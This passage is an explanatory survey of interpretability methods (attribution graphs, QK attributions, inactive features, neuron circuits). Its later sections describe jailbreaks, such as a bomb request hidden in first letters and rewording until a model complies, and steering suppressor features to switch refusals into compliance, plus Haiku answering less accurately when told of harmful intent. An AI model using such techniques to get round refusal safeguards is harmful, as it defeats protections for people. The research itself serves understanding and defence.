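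In more complicated networks, several explanations can still fit the results even after interventions. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. Some networks also matched more than one algorithm perfectly in tests that intervened on their internal activity.

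Yavuz studied three language models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, as they answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France", on 28 of 32 questions. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

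Twelve neurons have 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the question and model. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, though Yavuz noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the results. Values from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect is general disruption rather than information about France.

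A model can use several mechanisms at once, so finding several circuits doesn't necessarily mean the method has failed. Ameisen and colleagues similarly say that a mechanism can matter without being necessary, since their graphs often contain parallel paths. A graph can't establish that the path an analyst highlights is the only one, or that the model needs every feature in that path.

Different circuits can also describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that changing the statistics of the input, while keeping the task the same, produced circuits with different components that performed the same computation. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits from different but defensible analyses were not interchangeable. In such cases, two careful analysts could trace the same behaviour and make different predictions about what the model will do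 next.

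## Repeated names and multiple-choice answers, where attention does the work

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "Sally" next. In the original attribution graph, a strong edge runs directly from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" token to the output "Sally". This explains very little, because the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that token and not "visiting" or "sad".

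Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers B, and the graph contains an edge from "B" features on the letter B to the output B. If Haiku had wrongly chosen A, the graph would probably have looked just as convincing, with an edge from "A" features on the letter A to the output A.

In both prompts, the important step happens in the QK circuits of attention heads, which determine where a name or letter comes from. The graph omits this step because the tracing method freezes attention patterns. Hanna and Ameisen explain that this detaches the softmax, which turns attention scores into a pattern, while the OV circuit stays in the trace. A head with 90% of its attention on the letter B can therefore contribute a large edge, but the graph can't explain why the figure is 90%.

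Four months after the original papers, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added this missing part to the graphs.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A head computes a score for each position it could read from. The score depends on two residual stream vectors, x_q at the position that receives the information (the query side) and x_k at the position that might supply it (the key side):

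score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

The matrix W_QK, which here includes a constant scaling factor, is the same on every prompt. If a sparse dictionary rewrites both vectors as sums of features, the product expands into one term for each pair of features, just as (a + b)(c + d) expands into four products. The term for feature i on the query side and feature j on the key side is

contribution = activation of i × activation of j × (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j)

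where d_i and d_j are the features' decoder vectors. The full expansion, given in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), also has terms for constant biases on both sides. Kamath and colleagues include the dictionary's errors as well. All the terms together add up to the score, and this breakdown is a QK attribution.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two features are active on the second "Aunt" and two on "Sally", and that there are no biases or errors:

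| Feature on the second "Aunt" (activation) | Feature on "Sally" (activation) | Weight of the pair | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name comes next (2) | Name (2) | 0.5 | 2 |
| A name comes next (2) | Name of an aunt or uncle (4) | 0 | 0 |
| An aunt's name comes next (3) | Name (2) | 0 | 0 |
| An aunt's name comes next (3) | Name of an aunt or uncle (4) | 0.5 | 6 |

"Sally" gets a score of 8. If the text also mentions a friend called Tom, "Tom" gets a score of 2, because it has the general name feature but not the one for aunts and uncles. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and then scales the results to add up to one, so "Sally" gets e⁶, or about 400, times as much attention as "Tom". The pair of aunt features explains why the head attends more to "Sally" than to "Tom", and the pair of general name features explains why it attends more to either name than to a word like "sad".

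### Finding the heads behind an edge

A model has many heads, so researchers also need to know which ones matter for a particular edge. Kamath and colleagues calculate a head loading, the amount that one head contributes to the edge:

head loading = a_s × a_t × (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h(p_s, p_t)

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, and v_s and v_t are their decoder vectors. O_h V_h is the OV circuit of head h, and the last factor is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. If the product of the other factors is 2 for each of two heads, and their attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, their loadings are 1.8 and 0.2. A researcher would look first at the QK attribution of the head with loading 1.8.

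This calculation is impractical in a transcoder graph because an edge can span many layers, and the signal may pass through attention heads in several of them. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so a signal has 13 options at each layer, including skipping attention. That makes 2,197 possible routes across three layers and about 4.8 million across six, without counting the intermediate token positions where the signal could stop. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

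Kamath and colleagues kept edges from passing through more than one attention head by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. They also tried using dictionary features on the attention layers alone, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

With SAEs, unlike transcoders, an edge from one set of features to the next passes through an MLP. Because the MLP is nonlinear, the edge may hold only for this prompt and for small changes. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examines a related weakness in graphs between TopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest features, so an intervention can move a feature above or below the cutoff. Such a graph predicted the new activations far better when it also included features that had just missed the cutoff and the strongest features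 were selected again after the predicted change.

### Why Haiku repeats "Sally"

The edges from "Sally" to the output run through a small set of heads. According to the QK attributions, these heads combine a rule to attend to any name with a rule to attend to the name of an aunt or uncle.

The second rule requires the "Sally" token to carry the information that Sally is an aunt. Other heads add this information by attending from "Sally" to the "Aunt" just before it. Their attention scores come mainly from a "first name" feature on the query side and a feature for titles before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. The heads turn the "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature on "Sally", which later heads can use to find "Sally" when the word "Aunt" appears again.

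This is a version of induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeats what came after it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in toy models and found that these heads develop only when there are at least two attention layers. The two steps in Haiku illustrate why, since one head has to write the information that a later head attends to.

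To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the chosen heads' QK circuits read them. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This test is more specific than suppressing the features everywhere, because the OV circuits could still have copied "Sally" if the heads had attended to it.

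However, the researchers had to change about 3–10% of the heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start doing so, like the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. The explanation therefore covers a group of heads that can partly replace one another, so it would be hard to establish what any single head contributes.

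Attention can also use several kinds of match at once. In a version of the prompt about Aunt Mary Sue, Haiku must write "Sue" after "Aunt Mary". A "Mary" feature on the query side matches a "token after Mary" feature on the key side. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other, and a bias on the query side favours names in general. Kamath and colleagues describe even this account as a dramatic oversimplification.

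### How Haiku chooses B

For the World War II question, Kamath and colleagues had suspected that Haiku internally marks the right option as correct and that attention heads then attend to the marked option. The QK attributions support this. A query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question interacts with a key-side "correct answer" feature. The query-side bias also interacts with "correct answer" features, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even without a multiple-choice question.

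The researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B and added it to those of A or C. This changed Haiku's answer, as expected if the heads select whichever option has that feature.

The new method explains how Haiku finds the marked option, but how it determines that 1945 is correct remains mostly unexplained. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features for 1945 as the end of World War II and on features for the war in the question, but error nodes hide most of the connections between tokens.

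In another example, Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when the colour is changed to red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. The researchers call them concordance and discordance heads. A yellow feature paired with a banana feature raises the attention score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, and a red feature does the opposite. The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

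The original graph would not have shown this difference because the edges from "banana" start from similar features in both cases and differ in which heads carry them. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one on the query side of these heads, attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and the answer changed to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering, perhaps because several things have to match before a statement counts as correct.

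The same heads seem to check sums. Given "18+5=23?", they respond to features for numbers that are 5 apart, and there is no clear sign that Haiku calculates 23 first. This is consistent with the addition graph for 36 + 59, because checking a proposed answer is a different task from producing one.

### When a harmful purpose lowers accuracy

A November 2025 update from Anthropic also used QK attributions to help explain a safety-related behaviour. Goel, Gurnee, Wang and Batson gave 129 two-option questions to Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they began each prompt with a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

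Random guessing would achieve about the same accuracy. If Haiku had always identified the right answer and then deliberately given the other one, its accuracy would have been close to zero, so this result alone isn't evidence of consistent deception.

Haiku still seemed to recognize the right answers. In about 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, though the harmful statement had weakened the feature. But the heads that normally select the answer often attended to the wrong option, so the error did not come from a later layer reversing a correct choice.

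The researchers traced this to a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which in ordinary conversations is active when the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. On the query side of the answer-selection heads, it interacts with "harm detection" features on the key side and lowers the attention score. In one typical head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

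This can lead to a wrong answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the "correct answer" feature gives the right option a score of 5 and the wrong one a score of 2. If the right option also looks more harmful, the refusal feature might subtract 4 from its score and only 0.5 from the other. The right option then scores 1 and the wrong one 1.5, so the head attends more to the wrong option, although the model still marks the right one as correct.

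Steering supports much of this explanation:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No harmful purpose | 100% |
| Harmful purpose | 48.1% |
| Harmful purpose, "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
| Harmful purpose, "harm detection" strengthened on the wrong option | 81% |

Suppressing the refusal feature only on the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same effect as suppressing it more broadly. This is the best evidence that the feature acts through attention, because it could have changed the answer in many other ways.

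The evidence about the key side is weaker. Reducing the "harm detection" feature on the correct option should also have restored the answer, but didn't consistently. Other features may represent the harm too, and the dictionary's errors interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers could not explain.

The base model, before it was trained to be an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. The assistant training must therefore have affected the behaviour, but it could have either created the mechanism or put an existing one to use. The researchers found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for help with a fake invoice. They describe the work as preliminary and haven't shown that refusals in general operate through attention.

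### What the same heads do in other text

A head that selects answers on a multiple-choice question may do something broader in other text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined this in *HeadVis* with an interactive tool that shows a head's attention patterns over a large sample of text and computes QK attributions for individual examples.

None of the strongest examples for an answer-selection head were multiple-choice questions. The head was also active in dialogue and when the model had to classify a text's sentiment. In each case, it seemed to match a key-side feature for relevant content with a query-side feature for being about to produce that content. Luger and colleagues think the head has one general function, but they don't have a description precise enough to test on every example. The label "answer selection" therefore describes the head's role on one kind of prompt, and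 labels for supernodes can be limited in the same way.

Another head has three unrelated functions. It attends from one newline to an earlier one, which researchers already knew from the line-break study. It also links the parts of long words, and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions suggested that it should link the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers put each year into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Even attributions that were correct for individual examples didn't fully predict how the head would behave on others.

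Looking only at the tokens would have been misleading for a third head. In sentences that listed five cities and said they were all in one country, such as France, the head attended from the country more to a foreign city than to any of the country's own cities in 98% of 185 cases. But in a passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". The QK attribution showed a Zambia feature on that "a", which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

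### Dictionaries built for attention

QK attributions use features trained to describe the residual stream, and these may not be the best units for describing attention. Several projects train dictionaries on attention itself.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues developed multi-token transcoders. Each feature reads from one token position and writes to another, and a learned mixture of the heads' attention patterns determines how much information moves between them. For example, one feature attends to surprising inputs, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. These transcoders can show what information moves and where, but they take the attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain how those patterns arise.

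To avoid long lists of pairs, the team also tried learning separate query and key features and letting each query feature interact with only one key feature. The simplest version couldn't reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. It relied almost entirely on about a thousand features for various kinds of induction, and adding more features didn't help.

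*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* approaches the same problem differently, by training query and key dictionaries to reproduce the attention pattern, because much of the variation in the queries and keys doesn't affect that pattern. A learned mask then reduces the number of possible pairs.

By 2026, researchers were combining attention and MLP dictionaries to build replacements for whole models. Neuronpedia supports graphs of Qwen3-1.7B from the research group OpenMOSS, which have separate nodes for attention features and MLP transcoder features. Selecting an attention feature shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, so users can investigate why it attended to a token as well as what it copied.

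In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, described a replacement for GPT-2 with separate query, key and value transcoders, alongside transcoders for the MLPs. The value transcoders represent what a head copies. The query and key transcoders reconstruct the two vectors that a head compares, and the attention score follows from them:

score = q̂ · k̂ / 8

Here q̂ and k̂ are the reconstructed query and key, and 8 is GPT-2's usual scaling factor. Only about 10–20 query or key features are active on each token, with more in the later layers. Attention is no longer frozen, so changing the query features changes the score. But an error in q̂ or k̂ can now make the replacement model attend to the wrong token, which can't happen when the attention patterns are frozen.

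Luger and colleagues point out that each feature in a multi-token transcoder, like each attention feature in the OpenMOSS graphs, can write in only one direction. An induction head can copy almost any word, so a dictionary of such features has to split the head into many features, one for each kind of content, even though the head may be easier to understand as a single unit.

Some methods need no learned dictionary. One splits a head's weights into singular vectors, pairs of directions that interact only with each other. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that a few such pairs account for most of the relative attention in the Pythia-160M heads it examined. The effect appeared during training and disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the vectors, which suggests the model had learned to use these directions.

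*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for a small group of directions for each chosen property, such as an item's identity or its place in an order. Researchers can then calculate how much of a head's score each property explains and how much remains unexplained. If the groups of directions overlap, the result depends on which one the researcher removes first.

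### What a breakdown of the score leaves out

A QK attribution explains a score, but the attention pattern also depends on the scores of the other tokens. Suppose the invented example includes another aunt, Mary, whose name also gets a score of 8. The head's attention to "Sally" would drop from nearly 100% to about half, although every number in the table for "Sally" would stay the same. Researchers can calculate the table for each competing token, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the competitors that mattered. A head could also follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues note that studying one pair of tokens at a time would miss such a rule.

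Position also matters. If a text mentions several names with titles, each name should usually attend to the title just before it. Kamath and colleagues left the question of position for later. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change how a head compares two vectors depending on their positions. This information isn't in the residual stream, so a residual stream dictionary has no feature for it. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* suggests treating position separately, because turning it into ordinary features would probably make the features harder to interpret.

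A repeated name can have several earlier matches. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B weight such matches differently, and that the weighting depends on the context. A list of matching features could therefore identify the candidates correctly without explaining which one a head attends to most.

The number of pairs is a practical obstacle. If 100 features are active on each of two tokens, one head's score has 10,000 feature pairs, and with 200 features on each, it has 40,000. Kamath and colleagues rank the pairs by size, which works well when a few dominate, but many small pairs can matter when added together. The sparser query and key dictionaries in nuppal's replacement would have only about 100–400 pairs, if they reproduce the scores well enough.

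Computation can also be spread over many heads. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each multi-token feature to a single head, the dictionary needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. An SAE trained on two attention layers together needed about half as many active features as two SAEs trained on the layers separately. These results suggest that the natural units of attention often cross heads and layers. But as of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behaviour was hard to interpret in any single head and became clear only when several heads were viewed together.

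Further training can concentrate the computation in fewer heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 to attend to fewer tokens. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the influence between features, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. On average, explaining 90% of this influence took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions. The resulting graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may still spread the same computation across many more heads.

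## Familiar and unfamiliar names, where inactive features decide the answer

Even a graph that fully explained attention would contain only features that are active on the prompt. But sometimes a model gives an answer because a feature that would have prevented it was inactive. The clearest example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about the basketball player Michael Jordan and about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

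Without the conversation format, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This is a reasonable guess for a model trained to continue text, because the next words are very likely to name a sport. But when a user asks the assistant which sport Batkin plays and requests a one-word answer, Haiku responds that it is sorry but can't find a record of him. It answers "Basketball" to the same question about Michael Jordan.

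### Not answering as the default

The graph for the start of the apology has two competing paths. In one, sports-related features promote the names of sports. In the other, which wins, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. In ordinary text, these features are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says it has too little information.

The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in all kinds of conversations between a user and the assistant, so they seem to be on by default. They are strengthened by "unknown name" features, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, since part of their input comes from a general feature for first names.

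To answer the question about Jordan, Haiku must switch off this default. Lindsey and colleagues traced the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt, where those features were either inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. Features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features.

This agrees with earlier work. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find features for known and unknown entities. Steering these features made a model refuse questions about known entities or make up facts about unknown ones. The SAEs were trained on the base model, but the features also affected refusals in the chat version, which suggests that assistant training used a mechanism the base model already had.

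### A familiar name without a known answer

The circuit can fail when Haiku recognizes a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, one of the researchers behind the study, it said it could not confidently name one.

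Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan graph were weakly active on the Karpathy prompt, where they inhibited the "can't answer" features, but none were active on the Batson prompt. Recognizing Karpathy's name therefore seems to have helped switch off Haiku's default of declining to answer. Once Haiku was going to answer, a famous paper from his field was a plausible guess.

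Interventions support most of this account:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen the "known" features | A seemingly random answer, such as chess |
| Batson's paper | Strengthen the "known answer" features | An invented answer |
| Karpathy's paper | Strongly suppress the "known" features | Eventually a refusal |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress the "known answer" features | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
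| Jordan's sport | Activate the "unknown name" features | No refusal |

The last result is unexpected, because the "unknown name" features should promote a refusal. The other changes also needed activations far above those on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Attention may be another part, since Ferrando and colleagues found that the features they studied disrupt the attention heads that normally move facts about an entity to the final token.

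### Why the graph leaves out the cause

Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the features for conversations and has a threshold of zero. With invented numbers for the inhibition, three kinds of name give these results:

| Name | Default input | Inhibition | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | +3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Somewhat familiar | +3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Familiar | +3 | −4 | −1 | 0 |

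For the familiar name, the feature's activation is zero, so all its outgoing edges are zero and the graph has no node for it. The −4 edge into that node is therefore missing too. If the inhibition were −2, the feature would still be in the graph and a researcher could see the negative edge. A graph can show inhibition only when the inhibited feature remains active.

The remaining graph can still look like a full explanation. A graph of the Karpathy answer might run from his name through deep learning to the paper. That would explain why Haiku named this particular paper, but not why it named any paper.

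### Comparing pairs of prompts

If researchers suspect that an inactive feature matters, they can add it to the graph. A backward pass from its encoder vector gives all the edges into it, just as for an active feature. In the example, this would recover both the +3 and the −4. The difficulty is choosing which of tens of millions of inactive features to add.

Ameisen and colleagues describe solving this for Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin by comparing prompts with known and unknown names. They focused on features active on at least one prompt of each pair. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin, so they become candidates for explaining the answer about Jordan.

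This comparison requires the investigator to guess beforehand what matters, in this case that Haiku responds to how familiar a name is. The investigator also needs a second prompt that changes the name's familiarity and little else, and the model must behave differently on it. If Haiku had invented a sport for every unfamiliar name, the comparison would have contained no refusal features. Even a good pair of prompts produces irrelevant differences, such as the basketball features active for Jordan.

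"I don't know" features can be active even when the model can answer correctly. In an Anthropic update from August 2025, Isaac Kauvar prompted Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know, although it answered correctly when prompted to act as a graduate student or given no role. Varying the role and the number helps narrow down the cause. In the graph, features for role-playing as a child strengthen an "I don't know" path. A feature for problems that are hard to solve also contributes, but it isn't enough by itself, because it is active for the graduate student too. That feature is inactive for the square root of 25, which Haiku answers even as a preschooler.

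For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, Anthropic also used contrasting prompts to isolate relevant features. In June 2026, it still called it unwieldy to study conversations through their active features.

Researchers can also compare whole graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) matches the graphs for two entities by finding features that appear in both and belong to the same supernode, then measures how much of the total influence they carry. This helps identify the steps that two prompts share. A feature suppressed on only one prompt would be unmatched, and one suppressed on both would appear in neither graph.

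### Features one ablation away

Ameisen and colleagues suggest a search that wouldn't need a second prompt. Researchers would switch off active features and look for inactive ones that are only "one ablation away" from being active. In the example, removing the source of the −4 changes the total from −1 to +3, so the "can't answer" feature switches on.

They propose this only as a possibility, and an exhaustive search would take a lot of computation. With the averages given earlier, a 50-token prompt has about 11,750 active features in Haiku, so testing them one at a time would take about 11,750 runs. This would also miss features with several strong inhibitors. If two sources each contribute −4 and everything else contributes +3, the total is −5, and removing either source leaves −1, so the feature stays inactive. Testing every pair would take about 69 million runs, and many of the features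 that switched on would probably have nothing to do with the answer.

There is good evidence that such hidden features exist. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for sets of SAE features that two open models need in order to refuse harmful requests. Many features in these sets, 77 in Llama 3.1 8B and 1,656 in Gemma 2 2B, were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. But when the researchers switched off only the active features in the sets, the models refused many of the requests again. The inactive features probably act as backups that become active only when others are removed. A graph of the normal refusal would omit them because they are inactive during it.

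### Scoring suppressed safety features

By October 2026, there was a method designed specifically to find suppressed features. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, rank features by a score called counterfactual activation potential, or CAP:

CAP = z(drive) × z(suppression) × criticality

Drive is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream. Suppression is the total size of the negative contributions from active features. Criticality is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when researchers set the feature to zero. The z means that drive and suppression are measured in standard deviations from the average of the features being ranked.

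Calculating criticality for every feature would take too long, so Swain and Dutta first looked for features more active on refused requests than on harmless ones. They used about 86,000 prompts, five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and per-layer transcoders. This gave 50 candidates per model. Across the models, 78–100% of candidates turned at least one refusal into compliance when switched off individually. This is a weak test, but in Gemma 2 2B, 47 of the 50 candidates each changed at least 20% of the refusals tested.

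The researchers then had another model reword refused requests, without changing their substance, until the tested model complied. In Qwen3-8B, six of the ten features they examined became less active while their suppression increased. In Qwen3-1.7B, suppression of the highest-ranked feature quadrupled, and its activation fell from 59.6 to 11.9.

A further experiment left the prompts unchanged and strengthened only the features that suppress a safety feature:

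| Change | Average change in the safety feature | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressors × 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random features × 8 | −6% | 5% |

This is the best evidence that suppression can cause a model to comply, because the wording stays the same and random features have much less effect. In the reverse experiment, on reworded requests, weakening the suppressors or restoring a single safety feature rarely brought the refusal back, so refusal probably depends on several features at once.

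The method also doesn't fully solve the problem of features missing from a graph. Many of the safety features it examined became weaker but stayed active, so a standard graph could still include them. Its measure of drive is a net figure, because the residual stream already contains what the suppressors wrote. The feature with inputs of +3 and −4 would have a drive of −1, although it is the kind of feature the method is meant to find. If drive and suppression are both below average, their product is positive, so a positive score doesn't always mean strong suppression. Researchers must also label refused and harmless prompts in advance, so they must already know which behaviour they are looking for.

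*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), however, found that suppression of safety features did not predict whether an attack would succeed. In one failed attack, the graph shrank from 90 nodes to 33, but the suppressed features were related to the original task rather than to safety. A feature's disappearance between two graphs is therefore only a possible explanation until an intervention shows that the feature affects the outcome.

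### Why co-activation statistics miss inhibition

Corrections such as TWERA miss inhibition because they discard connections between features that are never active together. For example, they would discard the connection from a "known entity" feature to a "can't answer" feature that it always switches off.

Two features may never occur together in a sample even if neither inhibits the other. Suppose two unrelated features are each active on one token in 10,000. In a sample of 150 million tokens, they would be active together about 1.5 times on average and would have a 22% chance of never being active together. With tens of millions of features, a huge number of pairs would look mutually exclusive by chance. To identify inhibition, researchers need to know whether the target would have been active without the source, and they can't get this from records of which features were active.

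### Explaining a refusal that didn't happen

Safety researchers often want to know why a model did not refuse, object or disclose something. The joint report from five organisations lists this as an open problem for attribution graphs.

Lindsey and colleagues ran into the problem when they hid a request about making a bomb in the first letters of four words. Haiku spelled out "bomb" and began to comply, then refused in the next sentence. Graphs for the words right after "bomb" show mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path towards refusal. The graphs account for what Haiku wrote, but not for why the refusal features failed to activate.

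The researchers had to search for the missing features by hand. They found two that seemed related to harmful requests, active at about 30% and 10% of their levels on a direct request. They hypothesized that Haiku had not yet connected the word "bomb" with the request for instructions. When they activated a bomb-making feature on that word, "harmful request" features became active and Haiku could refuse immediately. This worked only when attention patterns were free to change. Activating features for bombs in general never made refusal the most likely response.

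In this case, the refusal features seem to have lacked input, so there may have been no inhibition to find. A search for features that a single ablation would activate would probably have missed them, because removing an inhibitor doesn't activate a feature that has no input. Another response may also have competed with refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), switching off the heads that select a multiple-choice answer in Llama 3.1 8B raised a measure of refusal from under 1% to about 5%, so competition from these heads explained only a small part of the missing refusals.

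A model's internal activity can also contain information that doesn't appear in its answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on a Llama model's internal activity to predict whether it would fail to answer a question correctly. On one set of questions, the probes did about 25 percentage points better than predictions from the prompt alone. The advantage was still about 21 points when the researchers excluded refusals, so the activity also helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A graph of a wrong answer might not show why this information didn't trigger a refusal.

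## Tracing with the model's own neurons

Many of the problems described so far come from the dictionary, which can lack the right features, divide concepts badly or take shortcuts. Using the model's own MLP neurons as the nodes of the graph would avoid these problems. Ameisen and colleagues tried a version of this in 2025, keeping only neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold, but these did worse than transcoders on the measures they used. The result fitted the common view that neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be useful units.

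*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a January 2026 paper from Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, challenged that view. It found that circuits made of neurons could be about as small as circuits made of SAE features. The researchers achieved this by changing which numbers they treated as neurons and how they decided which neurons mattered.

### Which numbers count as neurons

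An MLP first computes the activations of its neurons, of which Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 in each layer. A matrix called the down projection then mixes these activations into the 4,096 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons with dictionary features, including the one by Marks and colleagues on subject-verb agreement, used the mixed outputs as their "neurons".

The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which encourages meaningful properties to line up with individual neurons during training. The individual output numbers have no similar pressure to line up with such properties. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

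### A changed backward pass

The second change is to the gradients used to estimate each neuron's importance. As in transcoder graphs, the researchers treat the attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants on the backward pass. Each neuron's nonlinear function, SiLU, multiplies its input x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1, and they treat this factor as a constant too.

Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums of the same input, so multiplying the input by the plain gradient counts each neuron's activation twice. For example, if the fixed factor is 0.5 and the two sums are 3 and 4, the activation is 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6, but this calculation attributes 6 to each sum, for a total of 12. The method therefore halves the gradient at every such multiplication, which brings the total back to 6.

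A neuron's importance on a pair of prompts is then

attribution = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

Here v is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, v′ is its activation on a contrasting prompt, and m is the quantity to explain. For "The parents", m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and the contrasting prompt is "The parent". If there is no contrasting prompt, v′ is zero. This rule, called RelP, needs one backward pass. The usual alternative, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. The researchers ran Integrated Gradients with ten passes.

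### How many neurons a verb needs

The researchers tested the method on four kinds of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which calls for "have" and not "has". For each kind, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of prompts and tested them on 40 others. They replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation and calculated

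faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) ÷ (m with the full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every neuron has its average value. They also did the reverse, replacing only the circuit, which should remove the model's preference for the right verb.

A circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, though Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at each token. Circuits found with Integrated Gradients had to be somewhat larger when built from neurons than from SAE features, but RelP closed this gap. The comparison favored the SAE circuits, because they could include error terms as nodes. Neurons did comparably well in two Gemma 2 models.

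The evidence for RelP itself is more mixed. On a separate benchmark that used whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes, its average error was 0.08, the same as that of a simpler existing method.

### Why the two results differ

Anthropic's baseline selected neurons by activation, but a strongly active neuron may be irrelevant to the answer. Suppose neuron A's activation is 10 on both "The parents" and "The parent", while neuron B's is 1 on the first and 0 on the second. A threshold of 5 keeps A and discards B. If each unit of B's activation raises m by 2, B's attribution is (1 − 0) × 2 = 2, while A's is zero because its activation doesn't change.

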